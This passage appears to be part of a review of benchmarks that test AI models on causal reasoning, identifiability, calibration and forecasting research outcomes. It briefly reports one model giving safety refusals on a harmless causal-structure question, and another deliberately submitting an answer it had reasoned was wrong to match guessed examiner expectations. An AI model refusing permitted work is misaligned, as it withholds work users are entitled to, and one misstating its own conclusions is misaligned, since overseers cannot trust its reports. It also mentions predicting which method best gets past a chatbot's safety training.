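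Selection bias arises when the way cases entered the data creates a misleading pattern. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has either disease and no one else. Among its patients, 10% of those with the first disease also have the second. Patients without the first disease all have the second, because otherwise they wouldn't have been admitted. In the hospital's records, the first disease therefore appears to protect strongly against the second.

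Du and colleagues tested ten models released by early 2025. GPT-4o graded the answers against a detailed marking scheme, and its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the available points. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the points when it worked directly from the data and 43% when it could write code.

In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the brand name of a drink in simulated health data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was healthy when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it healthy in all four cases, so it was right half the time, but its answers followed the data no better than the other two models' answers did.

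Du and colleagues also gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they showed a bias in favour of men. A careful analysis finds no statistical evidence of bias within any field and no sign of Simpson's paradox. Every model tested gave either bias or Simpson's paradox as the explanation. The study that first published the data had concluded that gender affects funding, and a published reply had blamed Simpson's paradox. The models may have been repeating this debate instead of analysing the figures.

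### Choosing what to test

Most of these tests give the AI system data that someone else collected. Chen and colleagues also set a harder task, in which an agent investigates a failing production system. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair and explains the cause. The researchers accept an answer only if the repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the explanation scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

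In one example, a greenhouse's yield has fallen because irrigation runs about 12 times a day, when about 26 would be best. The infrequent irrigation stops the plants from getting a micronutrient, which damages their leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with yield only because they vary between batches of plants that differ in yield for other reasons. An agent that mistakes those correlations for causes will look for the fault in the wrong place. Three available treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. The correct approach is to change irrigation alone and then find the best rate, which raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

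Chen and colleagues built 540 problems and tested 12 models on 54 of them. The researchers could simulate every experiment, so they could see how far each investigation got. The results are from each model's first run.

| Share of problems | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
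| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

Over three runs, an average of 43% of Astra's answers were accepted, compared with 32% of Sol's and 17% of Opus's. The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control but often missed the right setting or a second control needed for the repair. When a system had two independent faults, no model repaired it more than 6% of the time.

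Across all the models, only 55% of working repairs came with a correct causal account. A repair can take little understanding of causes. One simple program ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three to see which work, and adjusts the best. It repaired 51% of the systems, about as many as Astra (53%), though it does not explain causes well.

Skill at one causal task also didn't guarantee skill at another. When Chen and colleagues told agents which causal question to answer or decision to make, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% and Astra no more than 77%, although Astra had done better than Gemini on repairs. The format may explain some of this, since agents had only four turns for each of those questions and some wasted turns on code.

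Poor record-keeping explains part of the difficulty with repairs. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed Astra the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Opus gained 13 points from having 30 experiments instead of 15. Agents also seem to struggle with this kind of investigation in other settings. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a game called CausalGame. Agents in the game run experiments on drones but rarely work out why some drones survive.

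### Checking other people's studies

Interpreting evidence often means judging someone else's study. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a system built to help with this. It examines studies that use difference-in-differences, a common method for evaluating climate policy.

Suppose emissions fall by 8% in a province that introduces a carbon price and by 3% in its neighbour. A difference-in-differences study attributes the 5-percentage-point difference to the carbon price. This is right only if emissions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places. If the province's factories were already closing, the study will wrongly attribute the resulting fall in emissions to the carbon price. A good study therefore reports whether emissions were moving in parallel before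 the policy began. ARGUS checks 11 points of this kind. For each, it searches the paper for relevant passages and has a language model judge whether the evidence is adequate. If it finds no relevant passage, it abstains.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a short, sound study of an environmental policy, then made versions of it that each contained one deliberate flaw. The language-model results below come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, unless another model is named.

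| Method | Flaws found, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2 |
| ARGUS | 8 |
| Model reads the whole study and checks all points at once | 9 |
| Model reads the whole study and checks one point at a time | 11 |

GPT-4o could recognise every flaw when given the whole text and a specific question. ARGUS did worse because its search step sometimes found nothing to judge. In a larger test with 33 planted flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of the flaws where the text described a bad design choice, but only 45% of those where the researchers had deleted supporting evidence.

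An auditor must also avoid flagging sound work. When Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in ARGUS, it caught every bad design choice but also flagged the sound version in 18 of 22 comparisons. A warning from it therefore multiplies the odds that a flaw exists by only about 1.2. GPT-4o raised far fewer false alarms, so a warning from it multiplies those odds by about 10.

Real papers were harder for ARGUS, which abstained from about 40% of its judgements on 26 economics papers. Two people independently assessed five of these papers and agreed on a risk level for 11 points in each. ARGUS gave an answer on 33 of the 55 points, matching the human reviewers on 8 and rating the risk as more severe on the other 25. Calling every risk "medium" would have matched the reviewers 26 times.

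ARGUS's abstentions were also unreliable. Both reviewers had found relevant evidence on 19 of the 22 points where it abstained, so it usually abstained because its search had failed. The sample of human judgements is small, and none of the 26 papers evaluates climate policy in the narrow sense, so ARGUS's performance on real climate studies remains unknown.

### Knowledge, application and calculation

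Newer models, at least, have less trouble with calculation than with research design. In CausalReasoningBenchmark, 83% of GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the reference study's margin of error, but it fully specified the research design in only 38% of cases. Some older models needed help with calculation. GPT-4.1's score on CausalPitfalls rose from 25% to 37% when it could write code, though o4-mini's score hardly changed.

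Older models could often apply a method when prompted but failed to apply it otherwise. Du and colleagues wrote each CausalPitfalls question at five levels of difficulty. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the confounder and says to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Without code, o4-mini scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. The easy versions also tell a model what to include in its answer, which probably earns some points under the marking scheme. Still, such a large drop suggests that o4-mini could often carry out an adjustment it wouldn't have made unprompted.

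Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o stories that mentioned effects before their causes, such as one about a fundraiser that succeeded because of a wine tasting, which had resulted from an art exhibition. When they asked directly what caused what, GPT-4o often chose the event mentioned first as the cause. It did much better when it first wrote out the whole causal chain and a program then read the answer from that chain. The improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the chain back to GPT-4o along with the story, which shows that the model could extract the right causes from the text and still fail to use them.

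The newest models' failures are harder to explain. GPT-6 Astra's investigations usually failed after it found a relevant control, which suggests that it understood the need to test causes one by one. But Chen and colleagues caution that they can't use their records to distinguish errors in causal reasoning from errors in statistics or in searching for the right setting.

Memorised answers complicate any test based on published research. According to the causal parrots argument, a model that answers a causal question correctly may only be repeating its training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) therefore argues that tests must exclude material from the model's training data, though it adds that memorised causal facts are useful to scientists, since most studies combine familiar variables with new ones. On the CauSciBench benchmark,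 GPT-5-mini averaged 54 for its choice of method on real studies and 82 on textbook examples. Memorisation could explain some of this gap, but clean data and simple designs probably explain much of it, because the model also scored 82 on newly simulated problems.

Remembering a study would usually raise a model's score, so memory can't easily explain why models did badly. The home-visit data and the Dutch grants are possible exceptions, because remembering those studies may have led the model to the wrong answer.

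| Test | One of the newest models tested | Could a model have memorised the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPitfalls | o4-mini (2025) | No, the main questions use simulated data |
| CauSciBench | Grok-4-Fast (2025) | Yes, except on simulated data |
| InterveneBench | Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | Less likely, though early drafts may have circulated |
| CausalReasoningBenchmark | GPT-5.3 (2026) | Yes |
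| ARGUS | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), but mostly GPT-4o | No for planted flaws |
| ACED repairs | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No, each control's role is random |

Only the ACED results include the GPT-6 generation. The other results probably understate what current models can do, especially those from CausalPitfalls and the ARGUS results for GPT-4o. ACED may also understate their ability, because it gives each control a random role. Knowing how real greenhouses work, which would normally help a scientist, therefore doesn't help and can even mislead.

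Most of these tests also provide little evidence of whether models recognise when data can't answer a question. Sawarni and colleagues chose only studies with a clear and defensible design for CausalReasoningBenchmark, so every question has an answer and a model loses no points by never abstaining.

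## Experiments that measure both skills in the same models

In the CausalDS benchmark, which includes the farmland scene, Leban and colleagues ask the same AI agents to predict outcomes, estimate causal effects and judge whether the data can identify an effect at all. Agents that predict well also tend to estimate effects well, but some of them often fail to notice when an effect can't be identified. Two other benchmarks, WorldReasoner and ForecastBench-Sim, score forecasts alongside the reasons for them and alongside predictions about the effects of actions.

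### The same scenes, three kinds of task

Each CausalDS scene has a hidden causal model. A language model turns it into a story about what influences what, and an automatic check sends the story back if it omits or reverses a link. The agent gets the story and a table of simulated data. It can write and run code but has no internet access. Since the scenes are invented, the agent can't have read the answers.

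In the farmland scene, the agent in a prediction task would see the soil loss for some fields and predict the loss for others. In an intervention task, it would estimate how much irrigation changes average soil loss across all fields. In a counterfactual task, it would estimate how much soil the irrigated fields would have lost without irrigation. The prediction tasks are simpler than forecasting world events because the agent only has to extend a pattern to new cases from the same scene. It doesn't have to look for news or allow for a changing world.

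In many scenes, the researchers' software replaces an important variable with several unreliable measurements and gives the true value for only a small share of rows, as low as 4% in the hardest version. This makes an effect harder to estimate but doesn't change whether it can be identified. An agent can therefore correctly decide that an effect is identifiable but still get its size wrong.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve agents, three times each, on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, and its mix of task types is based partly on published causal studies. The hard exam has 200 tasks about interventions and counterfactuals, and none about prediction. Most of the hard tasks use badly measured data.

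### Why the two exams have different leaders

The overall score combines wrong answers, errors in numerical estimates and poorly chosen ranges. Lower is better.

| Place | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra (0.21) | GLM 5.3 (0.56) |
| 2 | GLM 5.3 (0.27) | Claude Fable 5.1 (0.63) |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.28) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.64) |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.28) | GPT-6 Astra (0.73) |

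The researchers checked these rankings by repeatedly drawing new exams from the same tasks. Astra beat each rival on at least 96% of the redrawn realistic exams, but the order of the next six agents was unclear. On the hard exam, the same four agents stayed at the top. Their order depends partly on the scoring rule. GLM would fall from first to fourth under a rule that gives less weight to very bad ranges.

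Astra made more correct yes/no and abstention decisions than any other agent on both exams. It came fourth on the hard exam because of its 95% intervals, the ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. The penalty for an interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect. Suppose irrigation increases soil loss by 1 ton per hectare. An interval of 1.05 to 1.15 tons misses by only 0.05, but its penalty is 0.10 + 40 × 0.05 = 2.10. An interval of 0.7 to 1.5 tons has a penalty of only 0.80, its width, because it contains the true effect.

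All twelve agents were overconfident. Across both exams, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true value but the interval was too narrow, and typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Poor measurements made the problem worse. Intervals contained the true value 79% of the time with clean data and 29% with the worst data. This is poor calibration, so an agent can do badly on this part of a causal exam because it lacks a skill that forecasters also need.

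### Recognising an effect that the data can't identify

When a task asked which variables in a story influence which, the agents answered perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, and three of the six failures were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1. Later mistakes therefore rarely came from misreading the causal structure.

The agents had much more trouble deciding what an analyst could conclude from that structure. In 796 of their roughly 1,350 wrong answers on questions with a definite right answer, they claimed that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't. In 502 of those 796 cases, the scene was built around an instrument, like the irrigation subsidy.

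One task about the farmland asked which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation. The right answer was that the data can't identify this effect, even with the subsidy as an instrument. Seven of the twelve agents got this wrong in all three attempts, while Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro always got it right.

The records of the agents' reasoning show that they made the same mistake for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem but assumed that the effects simply add up, which the story doesn't state. Gemma 4 26B, a small model, assumed that an instrument identifies the effect. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct answer but submitted the wrong one, because it decided that the question probably came from a course where "the problem might not be that nuanced". It guessed wrong about what the examiner expected, so its exam result understated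 how well it had understood the evidence.

Agents also made the opposite mistake and refused to estimate effects that the data could identify. This happened most often in scenes that require the front-door method. Suppose a hidden trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. If researchers can measure the tar, and the trait affects it only through smoking, they can estimate how much smoking increases tar and how much tar increases cancer, then combine the two. Many agents noticed the hidden trait and refused to estimate the effect. On the hard exam's 30 tasks of this kind, the average pass rate was 41%, and individual rates ranged from 87% for Astra to 4% for Gemma.

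Agents that recognised an unidentifiable effect when asked about identifiability often missed it when asked for an estimate. On the hard exam, when the data couldn't identify an effect, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time if asked about identifiability, but declined only 36% of the time if asked to estimate the effect. Opus dropped from 88% to 52%. Some agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, didn't get worse. For the agents that did, a test made up of direct questions about identifiability would overstate how well they would do as research assistants, because users usually ask for an estimate without first asking whether the data can provide one.

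Most agents were much better at answering questions that had an answer than at deciding whether to abstain. On the realistic exam, Opus got every answerable yes/no or multiple-choice question right but correctly decided whether to abstain in only 60% of the cases that tested this. Kimi K3 scored 96% and 34% on these two measures, and Astra scored 96% on both. A benchmark with only answerable questions would have shown little of the difference between these three.

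### Good predictors and good causal analysts

The scores in Leban and colleagues' appendix can be used to compare prediction with causal skill, though the researchers don't analyse the relationship themselves. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are typical errors on the realistic exam, so lower is better. The last two show how often each agent made the right decision about an intervention, which mostly meant judging whether an effect was identifiable and declining to estimate it if it wasn't.

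| Agent | Error in prediction | Error in effect size | Right decisions, realistic exam | Right decisions, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.530 | 0.059 | 100% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.530 | 0.071 | 45% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.530 | 0.084 | 36% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.530 | 0.092 | 48% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.491 | 0.094 | 55% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.530 | 0.127 | 63% | 60% |
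| Kimi K2.6 | 0.532 | 0.146 | 55% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.531 | 0.161 | 57% | 63% |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 0.531 | 0.181 | 57% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.546 | 0.380 | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 1.069 | 88% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.538 | 2.101 | 37% | 41% |

Agents that predicted better also estimated effects better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean that both scores put the agents in the same order). This makes sense because estimating an effect often involves prediction. For example, if the records include soil type, an analyst can predict the soil loss for each type with and without irrigation, then average the differences. If those predictions are bad, the estimated effect will be wrong.

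However, the correlation of 0.83 comes largely from the three agents that did worst on both measures, Qwen, GPT-5.5 and Gemma. Eight of the twelve agents had almost the same prediction error, between 0.530 and 0.532, probably because much of the variation between individual cases is unpredictable. Fable's better score may partly reflect missing answers, since the typical error leaves them out and Fable failed one of the 15 prediction tasks every time. Qwen and Gemma are small models, so low general ability could explain their results. The exams don't separately measure general ability, so the correlation can't be adjusted for it.

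On the realistic exam, prediction scores had almost no relation to scores on decisions about identifiability, with a rank correlation of −0.09. This is weak evidence that the two skills are separate, because only 14 tasks on that exam test these decisions. The hard exam has 45 such tasks, and its results have a correlation of 0.40 with the same prediction scores. With only twelve agents, a correlation has to be above about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so neither figure is clearly different from zero or from a moderate positive correlation.

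The decision scores are also noisy. Agents' ranks on the two exams correlate at only 0.46, partly because the exams contain different tasks. If 0.46 is the reliability of the score, even a true correlation of 0.6 between prediction and identification would on average appear as about 0.4. Results also vary between repeated attempts. In one group of five unidentifiable effects, Qwen recognised each as unidentifiable at least once in three attempts, but recognised only one of them every time.

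Familiar-sounding stories can also affect both prediction and causal judgement. Leban and colleagues tested two agents, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen, on ten problems, each written as four different stories with the same data and causal structure. Kimi K2.6 usually gave identical answers to all four versions. But in one front-door problem, both agents refused to estimate the effect in the same two stories and attempted it in the other two. In a prediction problem, Qwen ranked the cases by likelihood in nearly the same order whichever story it read, but on one version its probabilities were poorly calibrated and its Brier score rose from about 0.05 to 0.13.

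Agents with opposite strengths provide better evidence that the skills are separate. GLM 5.3 was much better than GPT-5.5 at estimating effects on both exams, and better at prediction on the realistic one. GPT-5.5 was better at deciding which effects could be identified, by 88% to 45% on the realistic exam and 83% to 72% on the hard one. Neither task difficulty nor the agents' general ability can explain this pattern.

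Working style might explain part of it. GPT-5.5 typically ran one script and submitted the result, while GLM typically ran three on the realistic exam and nine on the hard one. GPT-5.5 might have estimated better if it had checked its work, although Astra also typically ran a single script and estimated effect sizes most accurately on the realistic exam. GPT-5.5 was also quick to abstain, even on many questions it could have answered, and this tendency would have helped it on the unidentifiable ones. Even allowing for this, the results suggest that calculating an effect and judging whether the calculation is justified are at least partly different skills.

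Prediction is a calculation task. This fits CausaLab's results, where GPT-5.2-high predicted well from passive records but described the causal links poorly. Astra's results show that one system can both forecast and interpret evidence well, so training that improves one skill doesn't have to harm the other.

### Correct forecasts and the events behind them

CausalDS has exact answers, but its scenes are invented. WorldReasoner instead uses real forecasting questions, such as whether ChatGPT would reach one billion users by a given date. Chi and colleagues separately score the forecast, the sources the agent cites and its account of what is causing the outcome. This account is a graph of dated events, with arrows showing how one leads to another.

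Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 questions, leaving out any question that opened before a model's training data ended. They scored the forecasting agent's graph of events against a reference graph that other AI agents reconstructed after the question resolved. Those agents rated the importance of each event in the reference graph, and the top five became the key events. The forecasting agent got credit for a key event if its own graph contained an event with similar wording and a date within a week of it.

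| | Right forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Key events named, without search | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Key events named, with search | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Cited sources that proved relevant, with search | 62.6% | 48.0% |

When the agents couldn't search for news, their accounts were almost as good for wrong forecasts as for right ones. With search, the accounts for right forecasts included 2.8 percentage points more of the key events. Each question has five key events, so this is about one extra event for every seven questions. The difference was positive for all six models, ranging from 1.1 to 3.9 points, so it is less likely to be due to a single model.

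This doesn't show that better causal accounts produced better forecasts. Some questions get more news coverage than others, which could make both the outcome and the key events easier to find. The larger difference in sources fits that explanation. Across the six models, those with better accounts tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.66 in the set-up with search. But six models are too few to rule out chance, and they didn't all answer the same questions because their training data ended at different times.

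WorldReasoner makes a more direct comparison by testing the same models with and without building a causal graph before they forecast. Building the graph lowered average accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4% when the models could search, with all six getting worse, and from 58.7% to 56.6% when they couldn't. Writing out the causes therefore didn't help the models forecast, at least in the form WorldReasoner required. Building the graph may have distracted them from weighing the evidence, or they may have had trouble turning a list of causes into a probability, which is the explanation Chi and colleagues favour. The day before questions resolved, GPT-4o named a similar share of the key events to Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% against 13.3%) but answered fewer questions correctly (67% against 80%).

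The key-event score is a limited measure of interpretation because an agent earns credit for naming an event whether or not it understood the event's effect. An agent that named a new competitor as a reason ChatGPT would grow faster could earn the same credit as one that named it as an obstacle. The reference graph covers everything up to the resolution date, so its key events may include some that hadn't happened when the agent made its forecast. The agent would have to predict those events to name them, so the score is partly another test of forecasting.

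The matching rule misses some correct answers that use different words. A more flexible rule raised the average score with search from 9.8% to 14.2% but didn't change which set-ups did better. A language model assigned the importance ratings, and the people who reviewed the reference events didn't check all the ratings.

As an outside check, Chi and colleagues compared the reference graphs with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. For 75% of 81 questions, the events in the graph pointed on balance in the direction that the price moved. For single events, the agreement was only 60%, compared with about 50% by chance. Traders often expect an event before it happens, so low agreement doesn't prove that the graph is wrong. But the graphs may contain errors, and these could hide a strong link between good forecasting and good causal understanding.

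### Forecasting the effect of a change

In ForecastBench-Sim, researchers can change the game themselves, so they don't have to reconstruct causes afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked nine models to forecast the later course of the game with and without being told about the change.

Knowing about the change improved the average score of all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models were just reacting to being given a condition. A placebo condition that changed nothing left Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score almost the same (0.165, versus 0.169 without it), while the real republic condition raised it to 0.360. The model was evidently responding to the condition's content. But a higher Brier score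 means less accurate forecasts, so this comparison doesn't show that it responded correctly.

Predicting the effect of these changes may take little interpretation. A treasury that holds 261 gold will hold 761 after a gift of 500, and it will probably stay larger for a while. The game's published rules describe the effects of a republic, and the models may have read them. As with a trial result, a forecaster can repeat a known effect without having learned it from evidence. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, not yet a full test of forecasting under interventions.

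The same game could provide a much better test. Civilizations that choose to become republics may already be richer or more advanced than others, so their later success would overstate the benefit of the change. A model that accounts for this should give different forecasts for a civilization that chose to become a republic and one that the researchers turned into a republic. Lee and colleagues plan to collect many simulated games to create questions about the first kind of civilization, but they haven't released those questions yet. Scoring both kinds of forecast would show whether good forecasters can separate what they observe from what an action would cause.

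The ordinary forecasts in the game help show how closely tests of forecasting agree with each other. Across 30 models, scores on the game's yes/no questions had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Reading errors don't explain the low correlation, at least for the nine models with detailed results, because those models answered almost all questions about the current state of the game correctly. The game may require different knowledge than ForecastBench does, or the scores may be noisy.

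If two forecasting tests agree this weakly, a correlation of 0.40 between prediction and causal decisions in CausalDS is not good evidence that those are different skills. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different models and CausalDS doesn't ask about future events, but it shows why researchers need several tests of each skill. The skills would look distinct if scores on two forecasting tests correlated much more strongly with each other than with scores on interpretation tests.

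General ability may also explain why the two sets of scores agree as much as they do. Scores on the game had a correlation of 0.48 with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. If ForecastBench's dataset scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with that index, general ability would explain all of the 0.43 correlation between the two tests, because 0.48 × 0.9 is 0.43. In that case, the tests would not both be measuring a specific forecasting skill.

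### What training on prediction teaches

To find out whether learning to forecast makes a model better at interpreting evidence, someone would have to train a model on one skill and test the other.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues came close to measuring both skills in the same model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula wasn't Newton's law of gravity, and it differed between sets of solar systems. The model seems to have learned shortcuts for predicting orbits instead of the law that governs them all.

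This is good evidence that training a model to predict doesn't necessarily teach it the underlying law, even when its predictions are excellent. It is weaker evidence about systems like Astra, because Vafa and colleagues' orbit model was trained only on sequences of positions, while language models are also trained on physics textbooks. The orbit model's shortcuts worked because the solar systems in the test resembled those in training. A model that had to predict orbits under many different forces would have been more likely to learn how force affects motion, as the theorems about adaptable agents suggest.

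Language models showed a similar mismatch between labels and stated rules in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. In a training experiment, practice at forecasting might therefore improve a model's predictions without improving its explanations.

No published study appears to have trained a language model on resolved forecasting questions and measured its causal conclusions before and after. Nor does any appear to have trained a model on causal problems and tested its forecasts. Asking a model to draw a causal graph, as in WorldReasoner, is a much weaker intervention because it changes the model's instructions rather than what it has learned.

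CausalDS would suit such a study because its software can generate new exams, so the model couldn't improve by remembering the first one. Its separate scores would also show what had changed. Training that rewards a good Brier score penalises overconfidence, so it might make the model's intervals wider and more accurate. It would be less likely to teach the model that an irrigation subsidy doesn't identify the average effect of irrigation, since a forecaster can ignore that problem and still predict soil loss well. If the intervals improved but the decisions about identification didn't, forecasting practice would have taught the model to express uncertainty about its estimates but not to recognise when it shouldn't give one.

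## Predicting the results of research and explaining them

Many researchers have tested whether AI systems can predict what a study will find. This task lies between forecasting and interpreting evidence. Suppose a company plans to test a new blood-pressure drug in a trial. A pharmacologist might predict success after working out what the drug does to blood vessels, while an investor might predict it because the last six drugs of that type worked. If the trial succeeds, both predictions were right, but only the pharmacologist could explain why the drug worked. Shmueli described this difference between explaining and predicting.

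### Early successes against human experts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, a test in which each problem consists of two versions of an abstract from a neuroscience journal. One is the original. The other has the same background and methods but a changed result, for example that activity in a brain region falls instead of rising. On 200 such problems, 171 neuroscientists picked the original 63.4% of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The models gave no reasons. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the wording of each version and counted the more probable version as the model's choice.

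The models could have scored well by remembering the abstracts, all from 2023. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text that a model predicted very well but an ordinary compression program could barely shorten. They found this sign of memorisation in the Gettysburg Address but not in the abstracts. A small model they trained from scratch, without the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

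Surface patterns are harder to rule out. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods too. But the original scientists wrote those background sentences after they knew the result, and their choice of what to mention may hint at it. Small models, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as larger ones. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on reversed text excelled at *BrainBench*, and concludes that language models are general learners of patterns. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on combining many noisy signals, and that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help. They expect human experts to keep supplying the explanations.

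GPT-4 had similar success predicting the results of experiments on people. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments, most of which probably showed randomly chosen Americans different messages or no message. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of imaginary respondents and compared its average answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

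The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and reports that GPT-4 was as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which are usually harder to match than one person's. To check for memorisation, the researchers separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations between predicted and actual effects remained high. In 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

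A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects even when the predicted sizes are wrong. If five messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, a model that predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 has a perfect correlation. GPT-4's estimates were similarly about twice as large as the real effects, according to Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. A model could rank messages well by recognising persuasive writing, without being able to explain what makes people change their minds or predict by how much.

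### Which research idea will work

Predictions about AI research ideas can be checked by running the ideas as experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons to predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, such as which of two methods would more often get past a chatbot's safety training. They also gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

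Without that training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they counted an answer only if the model chose the same idea after they swapped the order of the two, so random guessing each time would have scored 25%. The untrained model may have known something about the ideas and lost points because the order influenced its choices.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs about language models. The trained system got 29 right (64.4%), and the majority vote of five specialists got 22 right (48.9%). The result is promising, but the difference is only seven pairs. Guessing at random would score at least as well as the system about 4% of the time.

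Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. This second test is the best check on memorisation, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

Wen and colleagues did more than the other two groups to check whether their system relied on surface patterns. They used a language model to list hundreds of features that might reveal the better idea, such as more complex mathematics. For 289 of these features, the system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs in which the feature pointed to the better idea and 68.5% on pairs in which it pointed to the worse one. The system therefore can't have relied on any one of these features alone, though some of them may have influenced it. The researchers say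 they can't rule out that it uses misleading cues.

Training the model on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from 51% to 77%, but its accuracy was only 48% after training on written reasoning that had led to the right answer. The researchers suspect that this reasoning, which GPT-4.1 had written itself, was poor. Even so, training on outcomes made the model much better at choosing correctly without teaching it to give better reasons for its choices.

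### Newer models, newer experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent LLMs on predicting both the direction and the size of an effect. AI systems proposed and made changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second model and averaging its predictions with the first one's, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Each of the five LLMs predicted the new score from the code, the proposed change and the old score.

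R² in the table is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, so a value of 1 would mean that the predictions plotted against the outcomes fall on a straight line. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Average actual change for each unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
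| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a score improved by two units (one unit is the typical spread of outcomes on a task), Opus had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will fall short on the most extreme outcomes, because some of what made them extreme was unforeseeable. Someone who uses the predictions needs the reverse comparison, from prediction to outcome. The slopes of the two fitted lines multiply to R², so for Opus

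average actual change per unit predicted = 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80.

A user should therefore scale the predictions down. In this sense, the newest models overestimate effects, though by much less than GPT-4 did in social science.

The models could not have memorised these outcomes, because the researchers produced them for the study. But the eight tasks come from old public competitions, and the models may have read which techniques won. The design probably also made prediction easier than it is in practice. The researchers asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, and a model may recognise a poor idea more easily than it can choose among ideas that were all meant to help. Still, some results suggest the models did more than match patterns. The three best models predicted less well without the code, and better when they could reason for longer, with Opus rising from 0.35 to 0.49. Much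 of that evidence is within the margin of error, and the study did not compare the models with people.

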